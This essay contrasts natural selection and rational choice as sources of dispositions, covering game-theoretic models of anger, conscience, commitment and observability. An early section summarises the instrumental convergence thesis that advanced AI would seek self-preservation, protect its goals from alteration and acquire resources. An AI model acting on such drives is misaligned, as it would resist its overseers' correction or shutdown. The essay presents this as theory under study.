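# When natural selection and rational choice predict different dispositions

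## Two ways a disposition can come about

A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, for instance to avoid gambles or to hit back when struck. Rational choice and natural selection are two accounts of where dispositions come from. In the first, an agent uses its beliefs to work out which act best serves its goals, and does the same thing whenever the situation recurs. In the second, creatures that happen to have the disposition leave more offspring than those without it, the offspring inherit it, and after enough generations nearly all of them have it, without any of them having reasoned about it. Economists have built their models of behaviour mainly on the first account and biologists on the second. The two accounts often predict the same dispositions, but over the past three decades or so theorists have found several kinds of situation in which their predictions differ.

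The disagreement matters outside biology because the best-known predictions about advanced AI systems, such as that they will protect themselves and gather resources, rest on the first account. Whether selection acts on AI systems at all is a separate question, but knowing which predictions would still hold under a different mechanism requires understanding how each mechanism works.

### Deliberation

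Rational choice, called deliberation from here on, means choosing the act that best serves one's goals, given one's beliefs. Expected utility makes this exact. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. The deliberating agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

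Suppose a forager values a day's food at the square root of its weight, so going without is worth 0, four kilos are worth 2 and nine kilos are worth 3. One patch yields four kilos for certain, and another yields nine kilos or nothing with equal chances. The second patch yields more food on average, 4.5 kilos. But its expected utility is only 1.5, against 2 for the first, so the forager goes to the first patch.

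A utility function is a mathematical tool for describing someone who always takes the option they prefer, as Alger (2022) explains in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a survey of how selection might shape what people want. Economists do not suppose that people carry the function's numbers in their heads. The tool only works for consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the simplest case of inconsistent ones: somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of numbers can match these preferences, and the traveller drives in circles, using up time and energy with no lasting gain by their own standards.

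When the outcome depends on what other people do, the agent also needs to forecast their behaviour. Its best response is the act that serves it best given what the others do. In Alger's example, two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other effort *y*, the first one's payoff is (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The first term is the benefit, which shrinks as the neighbour fishes harder and leaves fewer fish, and the second is the cost of the effort. A little more effort raises the payoff as long as 10 − *y*/2 is greater than 2*x*, so the best response is *x* = 5 − *y*/4. This is 5 if the neighbour doesn't fish and 3 if the neighbour puts in an effort of 8.

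A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither party would gain by changing alone. On the lake, the only equilibrium is an effort of 4 each, which gives both a payoff of 16. Each would get about 16.7 if both held back to 10/3. But the best response to a neighbour who holds back to 10/3 is about 4.2, so two people who each deliberate about their own payoff will not keep to that effort unless something binds them.

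### Selection

Selection is a change in how common dispositions are that happens because some leave more copies than others. It requires variation (individuals differ), heredity (copies resemble their originals) and a link between the differences and the number of copies. The material payoff of an interaction is what it yields of whatever determines how many copies a disposition leaves, which biologists call fitness. Selection does not require genes. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) applied the same scheme to business firms, with imitation in place of heredity, innovation in place of mutation and positive profits in place of natural selection.

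Natural selection can produce the same disposition in foragers that cannot calculate. Suppose a hundred foragers inherit a tendency to visit the safe patch and a hundred inherit a tendency to visit the risky one. Each forager lives for one season, and food turns into offspring on the earlier scale: nothing gives no offspring, four kilos give two, and nine kilos give three. The safe type doubles every season. The risky type grows by a factor of 1.5 on average, provided that each forager's luck is independent of the others'. After ten seasons there are 102,400 of the safe type and roughly 5,800 of the risky type. Nearly all the foragers now visit the safe patch, as the deliberating forager did, though none of them has compared the two patches.

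The lake case is less simple, because how well an inherited level of effort does depends on the efforts around it. The useful question there is whether a disposition is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Alger gives the standard definition. Let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff of playing *x* against *y*, and let ε be the small share of the population that plays the alternative *y*. When pairs form at random, the common type earns (1 − ε) *w*(*x*, *x*) + ε *w*(*x*, *y*) on average, and the rare type earns (1 − ε) *w*(*y*, *x*) + ε *w*(*y*, *y*). Then *x* is evolutionarily stable if the common type earns more on average for every alternative and every small enough ε.

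Since ε is tiny, nearly all meetings are with the common type, *x*. So if *x* does better against *x* than *y* does, *x* is safe from *y*. If the two do equally well against *x*, the few meetings with *y* determine which does better overall, so *x* is safe only if it does better against *y* than *y* does against itself.

Suppose everyone on the lake inherits an effort of 4. A rare newcomer with effort *y* gets 8*y* − *y*², which equals 16 − (*y* − 4)². Any departure from 4 lowers the newcomer's payoff by the square of the difference, so an effort of 4 is evolutionarily stable. An effort of 10/3 is not stable, because when everyone fishes at 10/3 each gets about 16.7, but a newcomer with effort 4 gets about 17.3 and leaves more descendants. These spread until everyone fishes at 4 and gets 16, less than before the newcomer arrived.

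Selection and deliberation lead to the same number here because the first step of the test is to check whether anything does better against *x* than *x* itself, and a deliberating agent checks the same thing when looking for a best response. But selection doesn't necessarily lead to the best of several stable states. In the Stag Hunt, another of Alger's examples, a hunter who goes after hares always gets 1, two who hunt a stag together get more than 1 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag and hunting hare are both evolutionarily stable. A population of hare hunters can stay as it is however much a shared stag is worth, because the first stag hunter to appear has nobody to hunt with.

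### What deliberation predicts for AI

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, whatever they were for. He called them drives, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals raise the chance of reaching almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, works through the example of a chess robot that values nothing except winning games against good players. Five drives follow for it, and by the same reasoning for systems with very different goals:

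- self-preservation, because a robot that someone has unplugged wins no more games;
- goal preservation, because a robot that someone has altered to like checkers as well will play less chess, and the robot judges the alteration by the goal it has now;
- resource acquisition, because computing power and money buy better play;
- efficiency, including improvement of its own design, because the cost of a better algorithm comes once and the benefit lasts as long as the robot does;
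- consistent choice, because an agent whose preferences go round in circles spends resources and gets nothing for them.

For this, the robot needs a goal that extends into the future, the foresight to compare possible futures, and the habit of acting on the comparison. It doesn't need to care about survival or wealth for its own sake. Bostrom distinguishes the final goals of intelligent creatures produced by evolution from those of artificial minds. He would not be surprised to find an alien species that has feelings about food, injury and offspring, or that resents free-riders, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

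Omohundro thought that selection pushes in the same direction as deliberation, only less thoroughly. In the talk he points out that competitors gain by finding and exploiting a rival's irrational behaviour, so both markets and natural selection tend to weed it out. But they can act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, while an AI that examines its own design can look for all of them. It is easy to accept that selection is limited in this way, but doubtful that it pushes in the same direction, since a disposition can look like a weakness to a deliberating agent and still leave more copies than its rivals.

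### When selection mimics deliberation

The argument that selection and rational choice push in the same direction is older than the debate about AI. Alchian argued that economists could do without the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. Under uncertainty, he said, nobody can set out to maximise profits, because each action has a range of possible results and only one of them will happen. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will still be moving, and might call the surviving travellers wise. If the petrol were on another road, the traffic would be there instead, even though no traveller chose differently. In the same way, a plant grows on the sunny side of a building without wanting to, because the leaves that happen to get more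 sun grow faster.

According to this "as if" argument, we can predict what survives by working out what a well-informed optimiser would do, because the survivors should look as if they had done it. Alger and Weibull (2018), in their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the field's foundational questions to Alchian and to Milton Friedman, who took them up in 1953. They also state the argument's exact game-theoretic version, that an evolutionarily stable strategy must be a Nash equilibrium strategy of the game with material payoffs. A population that plays such a strategy therefore looks, from the outside, just like a population of materialists, agents who try to maximise only their own material payoff.

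Alchian claimed less than the argument's later reputation suggests. In his account, success means doing better than one's actual competitors, just as a race has a winner even if all the runners loaf. Selection can only favor behavior that somebody has tried. He also warned against inferring skill from survival, using an example from the mathematician Borel. If two million Parisians were paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years by luck alone.

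Another reason to expect the two processes to produce similar dispositions is that selection can produce creatures that deliberate. Robson and Robalino (2025) explain in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that local conditions change too quickly for an inherited routine to keep up. A forager can see which patch is rich this week, but its ancestors could not have known. A lineage (all the copies and descendants of one type, counted together) therefore does well if its members inherit their wants and work out for themselves how to satisfy them.

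An inherited desire for offspring alone would be a poor guide, because an individual has too few offspring to learn which choices produce more. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has the reverse odds. Someone who tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, ends up with A only two times in three and averages about 1.56 offspring. Someone born with a taste for A always chooses it and averages 1.67. An inherited taste reflects the experience of many ancestors, and the individual then deliberates about how to reach a goal it did not choose.

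That raises the question of which goals selection would instil. The subjective preferences an agent tries to satisfy need not match its material payoff, and much of the later literature models selection as acting on preferences while deliberation picks the acts. The natural first guess is that selection favours materialists, agents that try to maximise their own material payoff. This is right when an agent's payoff depends only on its own acts. Alger and Weibull report that in such problems materialists are stable against every type that behaves differently, as long as everybody perceives the options and payoffs correctly.

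Risk adds a second condition, that gambles be statistically independent across individuals. Robson and Robalino show that selection then leads to expected utility maximisation. With many carriers, their separate luck averages out, so the lineage grows at the average rate. If a single coin toss had decided the season for every forager at the risky patch, the first bad toss would have wiped out the lineage, whatever its average growth rate.

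The conditions are stricter when agents interact. According to Alger and Weibull's survey, the literature suggests that selection favours materialists only where preferences are private information and the population is large and well mixed. When preferences are private, others cannot adjust their behaviour to the type of agent they face. In a large, well-mixed population, a rare type almost never meets its own kind, and one individual's effect on a rival is negligible in the population average. Alger and Weibull also find that selection destabilises materialists in virtually all games if people can see one another's preferences. The "as if" picture can fail in four ways: others may react to an agent's type, success may be relative to a few rivals, similar types may meet more often than by chance, and a whole lineage may share the same risks.

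## Vengefulness and conscience as commitments

People often react to the sort of agent they think they are facing, so a disposition can benefit its bearer before they have done anything. Someone who always hits back may get hit less often, even though hitting back doesn't undo the first blow. Economists first studied this effect among calculating people who might bring it about on purpose, and only later asked whether natural selection could produce it too.

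### Gaining by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling described tactics in which a bargainer voluntarily and irreversibly gives up some freedom of choice, which he called commitment (*An Essay on Bargaining*, 1956; later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960). A committed agent is unable or unwilling to take what would later be its best action. This can help in bargaining because each side decides how much to concede by predicting what the other will accept.

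In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. If the buyer announces that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than not buying. The seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale, so he sells, and the buyer gains $4,000 because he made some of his own options worse.

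The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would do better to accept. Commitments can also conflict. If two people bargain by letter and each can send a binding final offer, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

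Threats depend on commitment even more. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be reporting what they would want to do anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way has nothing to gain from ramming. He still has a reason to bind himself to do it, because the threat can make other drivers give way, and the more certain he is to ram those who don't, the less likely he is to have to. Schelling writes that one can make such a threat believable by staking one's reputation on it, handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out, or pretending to want revenge badly enough to ignore the damage to oneself. He remarks that this last option is probably easiest for the "truly revengeful". In *The Art of Commitment*, he concludes that it does not always help to be, or to be thought to be, fully rational and in control of oneself.

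### How selection can produce anger

The truly revengeful have an advantage that they never planned, so selection might make them common. The standard method for checking this is the indirect evolutionary approach, which Alger and Weibull trace to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. The method has four steps:

1. Each individual inherits subjective preferences, not a fixed act like the level of fishing effort in the lake example.
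2. Individuals meet and play a game, and each deliberates by its own preferences. If preferences are visible, each also takes the other's into account.
3. Once play has settled into an equilibrium, the modeller counts the material payoffs. How satisfied anybody feels with the result doesn't matter.
4. The preferences whose bearers earned more become more common, and the process repeats.

The usual interpretation is that behaviour adapts much faster than preferences do, so play reaches equilibrium before the mix of preferences has changed much. Alger and Weibull call a type of preference stable against a rare alternative only if its bearers earn more than the alternative's bearers in every equilibrium the two types could reach. They call it unstable if some rare alternative earns more in even one equilibrium.

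In an ultimatum game, a proposer has 10 units of food to divide and can offer the responder either 5 or 2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A materialist responder accepts an offer of 2, because 2 is more than 0. A materialist proposer foresees this, offers 2 and keeps 8. The responder can swear beforehand to refuse 2, but the proposer has no reason to believe it.

Now suppose that another responder has inherited a temper. Accepting an insulting offer makes this responder so angry that it feels like a loss of 3. Accepting 2 then feels like getting 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than refusing and getting 0. An offer of 5 causes no anger. The proposer knows this and expects to get nothing from offering 2 but 5 from offering 5, so the proposer offers 5 and the responder accepts. The anger works like the house buyer's forfeit, except that the forfeit would have cost the buyer real money,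 while the anger lowers only the responder's satisfaction.

Everyone in this example deliberates, including the angry responder. The materialist responder ends up with 2 units of food and the angry one with 5, so anger spreads among responders. If responders leave offspring in proportion to their food and one in a hundred is initially angry, the ratio of angry to materialist responders grows by a factor of 2.5 every generation, so about half are angry after five generations and 99 per cent after ten. Materialists can't spread again once they are rare, because a materialist among angry responders still gets an offer of 2.

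An angry responder competes with other responders, so the 5 she earns should be compared with their earnings, not with the 8 that proposers get from materialists. This holds whether proposers and responders are separate populations or each individual plays both roles. Alger and Weibull note that the ultimatum game becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who proposes. Both types then earn the same on average as proposers, because anger about bad offers makes no difference to someone who is making the offer. They differ only in the half of their meetings in which they respond, and this gives angry individuals an advantage of 1.5 units per meeting, averaged over both roles.

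In this model the angry responders never refuse an offer, because their readiness to refuse leads proposers to offer more. Their spread does not benefit the population as a whole. Each pair still divides 10 units, so the average stays at 5, and the first angry responders gain food that proposers would otherwise have kept.

The equal split also arises because the proposer has only two offers to choose from. If the proposer could offer any whole number, a responder who visibly refused anything below 9 would get 9, because the proposer would rather have 1 than nothing. With perfectly visible preferences, selection would therefore favour responders who demand more and more, just as the first bargainer to make a binding offer takes nearly everything in Schelling's account. The example explains why a readiness to refuse offers at a loss can spread, but not why people's anger should track fairness.

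The result also depends on the proposers being flexible. Suppose a share *q* of them always offer 2, whoever they face. An angry responder refuses their offers and earns 5(1 − *q*) on average, while a materialist earns 2 regardless. The angry responder therefore earns more as long as *q* is below 3/5. Stubborn proposers do worse than flexible ones if there are any angry responders, because they get nothing from them and flexible proposers get 5. But if most proposers start out stubborn, angry responders may disappear before stubborn proposers do.

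Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asks why a victim would retaliate when the damage can no longer be prevented. He shows that in his model, mutants with an incentive to reciprocate reproduce more successfully, and he considers both visible and hidden types.

### Conscience

Commitment can make promises as well as threats believable. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) begins with blushing. A blush can embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage where people need to trust each other. Frank models tastes that develop because they help people commit to acts that will later look unattractive. The resulting tastes differ greatly from those in conventional models of rational choice.

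Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a case that shows how a conscience can benefit the person who has it. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and a stranger stops. The traveller offers a large reward, payable when he gets home. But he never does anything he expects to be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can see this and leaves him in the desert for the night.

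Suppose getting home is worth 10 to the traveller, the drive costs the stranger 1, and the reward is 4. A traveller without a conscience gets no ride and ends up with 0. If the stranger can see that a traveller would feel guilt worse than losing 4 at breaking the promise, that traveller gets the ride, pays the reward and ends up with 6, and the stranger ends up with 3. Travellers with a conscience do better, so conscience spreads. Alger and Weibull report a similar result from Güth and Hartmut Kliemt, who showed in 1998 that trustworthiness may be evolutionarily stable if others can observe it.

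Conscience differs from anger in two respects. First, it increases the total, since the two people in the desert get 9 between them instead of nothing, while anger in the ultimatum game only moves food from one person to the other. Second, it requires a sacrifice every time. The honest traveller has to hand over the 4 after every ride, but the angry responder never has to refuse. Someone who only looked honest would get 10 instead of 6, so conscience is under more pressure from mimics.

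The economist Jack Hirshleifer argues in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* that emotions guarantee people will carry out threats and promises even when calculation would lead them not to. Collins gives the two main cases in *Emotions*, part of a textbook on behavioural economics. Guilt holds back someone who would gain by cheating, so others can trust them. Anger drives someone to punish a cheat even when the punishment also hurts the punisher, so others are less likely to cheat them. Emotions are well suited to this because, unlike a cold decision to retaliate, they often show in the face and people can't easily switch them off.

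The models show that such emotions would spread if others could see them, but not that human anger and guilt arose this way. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the theory from the game theory of credible threats through evolutionary biology to psychology, where researchers have begun to test it in experiments. Economists are also still working on the mechanism. *Credible Threats* (2025), a working paper, notes that spoken threats are poorly understood. It proposes that they influence behaviour by interacting with beliefs and emotions, and that the effect can be large in settings where standard analysis predicts none.

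### Would a rational agent choose to be angry?

A rational agent can choose the same vengeful disposition that selection favours, if the choice comes before the offer. A materialist who has just received an offer of 2 should, by the materialist's own standards, accept it. But suppose that before meeting the proposer, the materialist can take a pill that causes a visible and lasting temper. Without the pill the offer will be 2, and with it the offer will be 5, so the materialist should take the pill. The answer to the question in Frank's title is therefore yes for the responder in the ultimatum game.

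Parfit describes a more desperate version and names it after Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. If he doesn't do so within five minutes, the robber will start shooting his children. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving up the gold, because the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee.

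Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it is rational for the man to drink the drug even though he then acts irrationally. He argues that a theory on which people should do whatever is best for themselves can imply, without contradicting itself, that they should become irrational. On this theory, each person's one aim is that their life go as well as possible for them, and being rational is only a means to it. If another disposition would serve that aim better, they should acquire it, even though it will sometimes lead them to do things that are irrational according to the theory.

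Acquiring a disposition takes more than deciding to act in a certain way. Parfit argues that the stranded traveller can't simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home. The traveller knows that he never does what will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. For the same reason, a materialist responder can't decide to refuse 2. The pill and the drug work because they change what the person will later do.

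### Judging the act and judging the disposition

The philosopher David Gauthier went further than Parfit, arguing that if a disposition was worth acquiring, acting on it is rational too. *Two Gauthiers?*, by Duncan MacIntosh, outlines the argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). People who are disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition get the highest utility they can practically attain in dealing with them. It is therefore rational for people to acquire this disposition and, once they have it, to act morally towards similar people, even when breaking an agreement would bring them more utility. Gauthier calls such people constrained maximisers.

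The argument works only if people are fairly easy to read, because someone who could appear trustworthy while breaking promises whenever it benefited them would do even better. According to Parfit (2001) in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to deceive others reliably, so being trustworthy is better on balance.

Gauthier applied similar reasoning to nuclear deterrence. If it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because it may prevent an attack, then it is rational to retaliate if the attack comes anyway. By the same reasoning, an angry responder who is still offered 2 acts rationally in refusing it, because the readiness to refuse was worth having.

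Parfit replies that a disposition can be worth having, and worth acquiring on purpose, even though acting on it is irrational. In his main counterexample, two people who cannot deceive each other are on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, whose only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. This works until the threatener, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a worthwhile disposition were always rational, it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die, which Parfit denies.

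Gauthier accepted this at first and later weakened his principle. Parfit considers several versions of it, which imply different verdicts on the angry responder. Suppose the responder's temper has brought ten offers of 5 that would otherwise have been 2, a gain of 30. Then a careless proposer offers 2 in the last meeting of the responder's life.

| What Gauthier's principle requires for the act to be rational | Verdict on refusing the 2 |
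|---|---|
| There was good reason to expect the disposition to pay when one acquired it | Rational |
| There is still reason to believe that acquiring it has paid overall | Rational, since 30 gained outweighs 2 lost |
| There is reason to believe that having it pays now | Irrational, since no later offers depend on it |

Parfit attacks the middle version by changing the island story. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. Acquiring the disposition has benefited the islander overall, so under the principle, the islander should still die over a coconut, moments before being freed. Parfit sees no reason to keep acting on a disposition because it helped in the past.

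The last version avoids this result, but Gauthier can't easily accept that version because he wanted to show that it is always rational to keep one's agreements. The traveller's conscience helps him while he is asking for the ride, but once he is home it only costs him money. If acting on a disposition is rational only while having it benefits him, then breaking the promise is rational whenever he can do it quickly and in secret.

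Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently adopt a policy and reject the actions it requires. The philosopher David Lewis had objected that it might be rational to intend retaliation but irrational to carry it out. Parfit agrees with Lewis because he thinks the policy doesn't require the acts. Readiness to refuse protects the responder, but actually refusing gains nothing and is an unwelcome side effect.

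Gauthier also argued that people would be better off believing his theory of rationality than the standard one. In an early version of this argument, the standard theory implied that people should make the switch. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with a short answer to that version. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, its implication that people should switch does not support Gauthier's theory.

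Parfit has the stronger argument here, at least for threats. His hardest case is a version of the robbery in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows its effects, so the man's crazy acts do no good at all. By Gauthier's principle, it would still be rational for the man to burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier seems to have moved away from defending threats. MacIntosh writes elsewhere that Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to cover both keeping promises and retaliating, but his 1994 theory covers only promises. The later theory can therefore still be used to defend conscience in this way, but not vengefulness.

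The two philosophers disagree less about how people will behave than it seems, though. Both hold that the responder does well to acquire the temper and that refusing the 2 leaves the responder 2 worse off. They disagree about whether to call the refusal rational. Their dispute does affect predictions in one respect, because Gauthier claimed that people who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to form the intention to retaliate. If so, an agent that accepts the standard theory can't acquire a temper just by deciding to. Parfit thinks such people could often still acquire the disposition, but he grants that they might have to use drugs or hypnosis.

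An agent can get around the dispute by changing its preferences. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) discusses situations in which others treat an agent well only if it doesn't maximise on its current preferences. The angry responder in the ultimatum game prefers getting nothing to accepting an insulting 2, so refusing is its best act by its own standards and is a loss only in material payoff. A materialist who took the pill would change its goals and afterwards have no conflict between the disposition and the act.

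### Timing and the ability to change oneself

The remaining difference between selection and deliberation is partly one of timing. Selection favors a temper if whole lives with one earn more than whole lives without one, and this requires no foresight. A deliberating agent compares the options open to it now. A temper is worth acquiring before the proposer makes an offer, but once the proposer has offered 2, a materialist gains nothing by becoming angry unless later proposers are watching. Schelling makes the same point about people who receive threats. Showing disbelief or obstinacy helps them only before the other side commits itself.

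McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found that timing also matters within selection. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) simulates pairs of players who adjust their strategies as they repeat a game many times. In one version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other in only about 6 per cent of runs, and usually neither cooperated at all.

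The researchers then gave one of the two learners a different rule, which aims to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close and to even them out when they are far apart. Most pairs now ended up cooperating, even though the other player was as selfish as before. The unselfish learner loses payoff at first because it sometimes cooperates with a partner who doesn't. But it cooperates conditionally, and its strategy eventually makes cooperation the partner's best response.

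When learning rules competed, the result depended on how fast players changed them. If players switched rules about as often as they adjusted strategies, selection favoured selfish learning. If they switched rules more slowly, the unselfish rule routinely invaded populations of selfish learners in most of the classic two-player games. This is probably because unselfish learning brings a benefit only after the partner has adapted, so an early comparison includes the initial loss but not the later gain. A deliberating agent that looks only a short way ahead would miss the gain for the same reason.

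Selection and deliberation also differ in what they can change. Selection can favour a temper that arises by random variation, and the creature does nothing to acquire it. People can't give themselves a temper at will, so when they deliberate about commitment they mostly rearrange their circumstances. Schelling collected examples. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders couldn't settle for less even if they wanted to. Police officers write the licence number on a numbered ticket before they speak to the driver, so that no argument can undo it. Banks fit time locks to their vaults, and some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver can't control the alarm or the lock.

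An agent that could rewrite its own preferences at will could become angry before the proposer arrives, but it could also stop being angry as soon as the 2 was on the table, and it would have good reason to. Parfit notes that it would be in our interests to lose our dispositions whenever they become disastrous. A proposer who knew that the responder could do this would offer 2, just as the house seller would hold out for $19,000 if the buyer could cancel his bet at any moment. To get the 5, the agent would have to disable its ability to change back and let the proposer see that it had done so. It would then be unable to drop its anger, even when a stubborn proposer made that the better choice. Creatures that inherit their anger can't switch it off at will, so they get the advantage without this extra step, but they also get nothing whenever the proposer refuses to offer more.

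## What happens when others cannot see the disposition

An angry responder gets an offer of 5 because the proposer sees her temper and expects her to refuse 2. A proposer who can't see tempers has to make the same offer to everyone. So whether vengefulness or conscience can spread depends on observability, which is how well others can see an agent's preferences or constraints before they act.

### The offer example with hidden tempers

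Suppose proposers know how common anger is among responders but can't tell who is angry. Everyone accepts 5, so that offer always leaves the proposer with 5. Only materialists accept 2, so if a share *v* of responders is angry, offering 2 brings the proposer 8(1 − *v*) on average. When *v* is below 3/8, this is more than 5, so every proposer offers 2. Materialists accept, and angry responders refuse and get nothing. If offspring depend only on the food from these meetings, the angry responders leave none and disappear in one generation.

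If more than 3/8 of responders are angry, every proposer offers 5. Both types of responder then earn 5, so selection favours neither. Materialists benefit from the presence of angry responders. The share of angry responders can still change by chance, and if it falls below 3/8, anger dies out as before.

Proposers may also be able to read a responder's temper only some of the time. Suppose they can do so with probability *p*, whatever the responder's type, and otherwise learn nothing. While anger is rare, a proposer who learns nothing offers 2. An angry responder gets 5 from proposers who can read her and nothing from the others, so she averages 5*p*, while a materialist gets 2. Anger spreads if *p* is greater than 0.4.

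Once more than 3/8 of responders are angry, proposers offer 5 to any responder whose disposition they can't see, and offer 2 only to those they can see are materialists. Angry responders then earn 5 and materialists earn 5 − 3*p*, so even slight visibility keeps anger common. At low visibility, whichever disposition starts out common stays common. With *p* = 0.2, for example, angry responders earn 1 and materialists earn 2 when anger is rare, but angry responders earn 5 and materialists earn 4.4 when materialists are rare.

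A materialist who could take a pill for a lasting temper would arrive at the same threshold. While anger is rare, the pill changes the expected payoff from 2 to 5*p*, so it is worth taking only if *p* is greater than 0.4. So neither selection nor far-sighted deliberation favors a temper that hardly anyone can see.

### What theorists have proved

These thresholds come from one game with two possible offers. Economists have used the indirect evolutionary approach to prove more general results about large populations whose members meet at random.

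Ely and Yilankaya show in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that if others can't see preferences, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. To see why, suppose that most people's actions are not the best material response to how others act. Now add a newcomer whose preferences favour a better response. Others can't tell the newcomer from the rest, so they don't act differently towards them. The newcomer therefore earns more, and their type spreads.

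According to Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, the economists Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 2001 that selection favours materialists themselves when others cannot see dispositions. Ely and Yilankaya's result concerns only behaviour, so it allows for other preferences that produce the same behaviour. If half the responders have hidden tempers and every proposer offers 5, play is a Nash equilibrium, because no proposer would gain by offering 2 and no responder ever has to refuse.

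Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, model people who meet in pairs and see each other's preferences perfectly, not at all, or some of the time. If preferences are hidden, stable outcomes must again be Nash equilibria. Every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changed their act alone would do worse, is then stable. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the pair a higher total material payoff.

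Efficiency follows from a 1990 argument by the economist Arthur Robson, now known as the secret handshake. On the lake, two people who both reduced their effort from 4 to 10/3 would each get about 16.7 instead of 16. Suppose that these are the only two efforts available, that everyone fishes at 4, and that a few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes. Any effort is a best response for them, so they can fish at 4 with the old type and at 10/3 with each other. They get 16 with the old type, as the old type does, and about 16.7 with each other, so they spread. The old type can see that the newcomers are different but cares only about efforts and catches, so it has no reason to change its effort when a newcomer fishes at 4.

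If preferences are visible, effort on the lake should therefore fall to the lower level that two deliberating materialists could not keep to, and if preferences are hidden, it should stay at 4. But efficiency is only a necessary condition for stability here. A game may have no stable outcome, and even if it has one, the population may not reach it.

### Which preferences can arise

Other economists have found that visible preferences lead away from efficiency. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) study biases, which they call dispositions, that make people pursue something other than their material payoff. Examples are altruism, spite, concern for status and overconfidence. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of biases, some degree of the bias raises a player's material payoff when others can see it. In those cases, no process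 in which higher-earning types spread will produce a population of materialists.

Their argument compares two effects of a slight bias, which moves a player slightly away from the materially best act and changes how others respond. Suppose one fisher visibly overrates fishing and puts in 4.1 instead of 4. If the neighbour stayed at 4, the fisher would get 15.99 instead of 16. But the neighbour's best response to 4.1 is 3.975, which leaves more fish and raises the fisher's payoff to about 16.04. The payoff curve is flat at the best act, so a small departure from it barely lowers the fisher's payoff, but the effect of the neighbour's response need not be so small.

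The proof requires that players can adjust their actions by small amounts and that the equilibrium is not at the limit of what they can do. It therefore doesn't cover the offer example, where slight irritation at a low offer would change nothing.

A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), works out where the population ends up in a game that includes the lake as a special case. Each fisher inherits a belief that a unit of effort yields more, or less, than it really does. If everybody can see these biases, the population converges to overrating each unit by about 0.53. Everyone then fishes at 4.21 and gets about 15.5, which is less than the materialists' 16. If people see each other's biases in only half of their meetings, the bias settles at about 0.26 and the payoff at about 15.8. The bias disappears only if nobody ever sees it. There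 is no threshold like the 0.4 in the offer example, because the loss from a small bias is so small that even a little visibility makes the bias worthwhile.

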